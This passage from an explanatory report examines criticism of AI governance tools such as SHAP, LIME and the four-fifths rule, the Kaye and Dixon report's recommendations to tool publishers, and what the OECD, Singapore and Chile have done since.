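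"Off-label" is generally a poor description of SHAP and LIME, but it comes closest to fitting when a rejected customer receives scores that are useful mostly to engineers. Even then, Ribeiro and colleagues had users outside engineering in mind from the start, and one of their examples is a doctor deciding whether to trust a diagnosis. The more important criticism of both methods concerns validity, or whether the scores support the conclusions people draw from them.

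### Models that people can read directly

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist whom Kaye and Dixon list as a source, argues that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models wherever possible. A post-hoc explanation that matched a model perfectly would be equivalent to the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. Rudin also disputes that interpretable models are less accurate, at least for tabular data with meaningful variables. In one of her examples, a few rules based on age, sex and past offences predict rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in US courts.

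The study by Kaur and colleagues offers some support, since their GAM was as accurate as the more complex model they paired with SHAP (0.907 against 0.904). But the study used only one data set with a modest number of features, and the argument is much weaker for images and text, where an interpretable model usually performs worse. Bordt and colleagues expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested this in disputes between opposing parties.

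### Where the dispute stands

Christoph Molnar, a statistician who wrote a textbook on interpretable machine learning, attributes many of the faults to misuse. He and his colleagues warned that SHAP and similar methods "can lead to wrong conclusions if applied incorrectly", a line that Kaye and Dixon quote. Common errors include ignoring correlations between features and treating scores as causes. Misuse accounts well for what Kaur and colleagues saw. It is a weaker defence of a governance tool that offers SHAP as the reason for a decision, because an official who reads the scores that way is following the tool's instructions.

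Defenders can also point to better ways of computing SHAP scores. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's score is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average. Fast algorithms also exist for models built from decision trees. Exact calculation removes the random variation between runs, but the strongest theoretical objections apply even to exact scores.

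In those objections, a feature counts as relevant only if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the model's output. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives examples in which relevant features score zero while irrelevant ones get nonzero scores. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no models with any number of features. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the failures to models with numerical outputs, including some whose outputs change only gradually with their inputs. These papers do not establish how often the failures occur in the models that organisations use.

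Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a job or a guarantor, and half of all applicants have a job and half have a guarantor, independently of each other. For an applicant with only a job, the job guarantees approval, so the missing guarantor is irrelevant. Yet SHAP gives the job 0.375 and the missing guarantor −0.125. A defender could say that the negative score is informative, because someone who knew only that the applicant had no guarantor would lower the chance of approval from 75% to 50%. The critics want to know what settled the decision, while SHAP measures how each fact changes the expected output. Their proofs are sound, but they count against SHAP only if the user also needs to know what settled the decision.

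*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) traces the fault to sets of features that the calculation should exclude. Olivier Létoffé and colleagues proposed a repair in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025), which keeps the Shapley formula but changes the payoff. With a payoff of 1 for any set of features that guarantees the decision and 0 for any other set, the job in this example scores 1 and the missing guarantor scores 0.

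Yet even with that new payoff, an applicant with both a job and a guarantor would get 0.5 and 0.5 from either lender. To learn what to change, an applicant needs a different kind of explanation, such as a similar case that the model would have approved. These explanations aren't unique either. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 for each person in a German credit data set.

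## What did the report ask of tool publishers, and what have they done?

Kaye and Dixon asked publishers to test their tools, document them properly and disclose who paid for them. They did not ask anyone to remove SHAP, LIME or the four-fifths rule. The OECD agreed with their concerns, but its catalogue still listed SHAP in 2026. In December 2023, the month the report came out, Chile withdrew the bidding terms that mention LIME, but it did this because of a new procurement law.

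### The recommendations

Kaye and Dixon want every tool to come with its developer's name, its release date, the results of any tests, and instructions on where people should and should not use it. They also want the cost of using it, a data policy, a version history and a way to complain. A note describing the four-fifths rule as "a first screen in US hiring" would deter most banks from using it. SHAP needs a longer note, because its scores suit only some questions.

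A conflict-of-interest notice would name whoever financed, supplied and published a tool and, for some software, whoever can change its code. Kaye told Hendrix that the creators of AI systems should not be "grading their own homework". That is a fair worry about governance tools in general, but it has little bearing on the methods behind the 38%. Of the five methods Kaye and Dixon looked for by name, only AI Fairness 360 began at a company, IBM. University researchers created SHAP, LIME, Aequitas and BlackBoxAuditing.

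For testing, Kaye and Dixon borrow the plan-do-check-act cycle from ISO 9001, a widely used international standard for quality management. For the SHAP plug-in in AI Verify, the cycle might run like this:

1. Plan: decide what the plug-in is for, such as helping engineers find faults, and set a pass mark before testing.
2. Do: run it on varied data sets and try to fool it, as researchers have already done with SHAP and LIME.
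3. Check: ask whether the tests themselves were good enough, with help from outside reviewers.
4. Act: publish the results in language that non-experts can follow, fix what failed, and start again.

Much depends on the first step, because ISO 9001 concerns how an organisation manages quality and lets it choose many of its own targets. A publisher could test thoroughly whether its software computes Shapley values correctly without asking whether a rejected applicant can use them.

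Kaye and Dixon argue that catalogue hosts should require this documentation before they publish any tool. They took the OECD's 2021 framework for comparing tools and expanded it to ten headings. In their version, an entry would include the tool's context of use, evidence that it is valid and reliable, user reviews, and any financial interests behind it.

"Risky Analysis" also asked the OECD to bring governments and other interested parties together to agree on best practice for catalogues, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to build an environment for testing governance tools. The World Privacy Forum repeated the second request when NIST called for comments on its new AI duties, and also asked NIST to work on labelling.

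### Does the number measure the goal?

Kaye and Dixon also suggest measurement modelling, a way of checking whether a number captures the policy goal it stands for. Abigail Jacobs, one of their sources, set out the approach with Hanna Wallach in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). Nobody can observe fairness directly, so people infer it from something they can count, such as approval rates. Jacobs and Wallach ask whether a measure is reliable, meaning that it gives similar results when repeated, and whether it is valid. Validity includes whether the measure reflects what people mean by fairness and what happens once they start to rely on it.

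Chile's bidding terms make a good test case because a government agency used them to buy AI. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) describes the agency, SUSESO, which hears appeals over medical leave. About 80 people there handle some 200,000 claims a year. SUSESO commissioned a model to speed up those claims and an audit of another model that it uses for mental health claims. Evaluators scored both models with several measures, including the disparate impact ratio, which compares two groups' approval rates.

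Suppose that 80 of every 100 claims from one group are valid, and 60 of every 100 from another. If a model approved every valid claim and no others, the ratio of the groups' approval rates would be 0.75, which fails the four-fifths test. Approving 70 of every 100 claims from each group would raise the ratio to 1, but the model would then refuse at least 10 valid claims from the first group and approve at least 10 invalid ones from the second.

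If the goal is to pay people who are too ill to work, the ratio doesn't measure whether that happens. Comparing wrongful refusals would come closer, provided that someone can tell which claims were valid. If "valid" only means that an official approved the claim in the past, the comparison will repeat the officials' mistakes.

Moya, who manages SUSESO's technology projects, told Kaye that people who favour full automation could use a good fairness result to support their case. That result is a ratio of approval rates, which is very weak evidence for taking humans out of the decision.

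ChileCompra, the procurement agency, is among the seven publishers only because its terms mention LIME. But the terms also required equity metrics in general, which probably explains why SUSESO's models were scored on disparate impact. A search of the document for named methods would not have revealed this connection. Kaye does not say whether anyone applied a cut-off of 0.8 to the disparate impact scores. ChileCompra's approach is already close to measurement modelling, because its terms stressed the need to evaluate the equity metrics themselves and the accompanying guidance told the buyer, rather than the vendor, to determine which ones were appropriate.

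### How the methods reached official guidance

Luca Nannini is another of Kaye and Dixon's sources. His 2023 paper with colleagues, *Explainability in AI Policies*, compared policy documents from the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom with research on explanation. The policies often relied on coarse ideas of what an explanation is, and there was no consensus on what makes one valid.

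An official who has to name a technique under those conditions will probably choose a familiar one. SHAP and LIME work with any model and, as Kaye and Dixon note, have plenty of accessible documentation. This explanation is plausible, but Nannini and colleagues did not test it on these tools. None of the six tools that include SHAP, LIME or Shapley values is a national document from the places they studied.

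Kaye and Dixon suggest that the four-fifths rule spread differently from SHAP. Specialists openly discuss SHAP's problems, but fewer people may know about the rule's, especially when the rule is hidden in a software package.

Companies also helped write some of the guidance. The Monetary Authority of Singapore developed Veritas with a consortium of financial institutions and technology firms. Kaye told Hendrix that policymakers sometimes accept industry's answers without questioning them. Companies' influence is easy to overstate, though. IBM is a leading member of the foundation that now steers AI Verify, but IBM's fairness package was already in the 2022 pilot, before the foundation was created in June 2023.

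### What the publishers replied

Karine Perset, who leads the OECD's working party on AI governance, told Andrews that the OECD knew about the concerns and agreed with them. She said it could not vet every tool and did not endorse the ones it listed. The OECD was working on a way for people to report problems and taking feedback on options for red-teaming SHAP and LIME, which means deliberately trying to make them fail.

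Andrews quotes no other publisher. VentureBeat quotes none, though it says IBM, Microsoft and Google developed or distributed some of the tools and techniques. Dixon told VentureBeat that the OECD had shown it was willing to help and that NIST wanted to do the work too. She thought concentrated effort could bring "meaningful improvements" within six months.

The OECD's position on vetting is confusing. Its *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* carries a disclaimer that the contents are "not vetted or endorsed by the OECD or its member countries". Yet the OECD tells people who submit a tool that it "will be vetted by the OECD" before publication, and its description of how it compiles the catalogue says the secretariat vets submissions for "accuracy and objectivity". These statements are compatible if staff check only that a tool's description is accurate, and not that the tool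 works, but a reader is unlikely to guess that.

Kaye and Dixon hold hosts responsible for ensuring that the tools they list are fit for purpose. That is a lot to ask of an open catalogue, and Perset's defence is partly reasonable. But the OECD could have added a note to the 15 entries that Kaye and Dixon had identified without vetting the whole catalogue. A general disclaimer is not an adequate substitute, because it appears under disputed and undisputed methods alike, so it doesn't help users choose between them.

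The defence is weaker for AI Verify. According to its documentation, the framework "does not define ethical standards" and does not guarantee that a tested system is free from bias. This warns users about the system being tested, but the critics object to the test itself. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority is also more than a host, because it chose SHAP and built it into its own software.

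Veritas has the most useful caveat of the three. In guidance from 2020, its developers told financial firms that every fairness measure has limitations and that choosing one is "a context-dependent ethical question". A bank that reads this at least knows it has a decision to make. The caveat would be more useful if it appeared beside the four-fifths rule, which is in the 2022 guidance.

### What has changed since 2023

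The evidence of what publishers have done since the report is clearest for the OECD and Chile. In 2026 the OECD still had an entry for SHAP, which described it as "theoretically sound" and gave its citation count as 18,717. The phrase is a defensible description of the proof behind Shapley values, but a poor guide to whether the scores answer a particular user's question. The OECD also still listed AI Fairness 360 in 2025. Its entry, *IBM AI Fairness 360*, advertises more than 70 fairness metrics and 10 methods for reducing bias.

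In 2026, the OECD also still listed Data Shapley, another of the 15 entries. Its place among them was always doubtful, because most objections to SHAP as an explanation of individual decisions do not apply to it. Data Shapley estimates how much each training example contributes to a model's performance.

A 2024 version of the OECD catalogue already included the general disclaimer under an entry for SHAP. Perset had told Andrews much the same thing when the report came out, so there is no good reason to credit the report with the disclaimer.

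Chile's terms had been mandatory for about a year when ChileCompra revoked them, along with its other procurement templates, to adjust them to the new law. It published optional guidance that month. Kaye describes the guidance as similar to the old terms, so the main loss was the obligation to follow them. That may matter, since Moya said the mandatory version had pushed him to spend time on ethical questions despite tight deadlines and budgets. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Best practices in procuring AI* (2025) describes many potential vendors, even large ones, as unfamiliar with the ethical requirements. The project's team had to produce guides to the requirements and invest in training.

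The US Government Accountability Office's framework and the NITI Aayog paper were both published in 2021. Correcting either would take a new edition or a notice beside the old one.

Kaye and Dixon called their report a "living document" and promised regular updates, but the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance* page lists no revised edition. The organisation turned instead to case studies and a podcast series about people who use the tools, which it introduced in *How AI Governance Tools Put Policy into Practice in Canada and Chile*.

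### What use revealed

The case studies led to a workshop paper, *Uncovering Areas for AI Governance Tools Refinement through Real-World Use Case Analysis* (Kaye, 2025), which compares how tools from Canada, Chile and Singapore worked in practice. Kaye examines how the tools are implemented, how users apply and interpret the metrics, and users' interests and motives. She concludes that publishers should assess tools adequately before release, but that some faults may appear only when people use them. In 2024 she had stressed to Hendrix the need for better evaluation before publication. The later conclusion is more realistic, but it also means that some people affected by an AI system will be exposed to faults that nobody has found yet.

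A search for SHAP and LIME would miss the kind of fault that SUSESO encountered. Moya complained mainly that the template gave more weight to price and competition than to a vendor's experience with bias, security and explanation. A careful reviewer could have spotted that in advance. The template also lacked guidance on how officials should work with a model's output, a gap that became pressing once the agency had to decide whether to automate claims fully. Moya still thought the template had done some good, because it forced vendors to analyse the impact of their systems and document them. It also led colleagues in other units to take the new criteria seriously.

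Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which is not one of the seven tools, came into use in 2019. Its designers later reviewed it and updated its criteria, its requirements and the way it scores risk. This is roughly the cycle of testing and revision that Kaye and Dixon recommend, but the World Privacy Forum does not claim credit for it.

Progress on independent testing is harder to find. The World Privacy Forum joined a NIST consortium on AI safety in 2024, along with more than 200 other organisations. In its 2025 comments on the US government's AI Action Plan, it still called for a "verifiable, repeatable" setting in which to test governance tools. That suggests NIST had not yet built one, and validation of such tools remains rare.

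The catalogue has kept growing, and many of the newer entries deal with generative AI. Some again raise the concern about companies setting the tests for their own products. In June 2026 the OECD added an evaluation of an Amazon model under Amazon's own safety framework, and a Salesforce benchmark for business AI agents, which Salesforce also sells. Both descriptions name the company, so an alert reader can see its commercial interest.

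Other entries raise new measurement problems. TrustEval, which the OECD listed in November 2026, tests generative models for safety, fairness, privacy and truthfulness by having another AI model judge each response. Anyone who relies on its results needs to know how accurate those judgments are.
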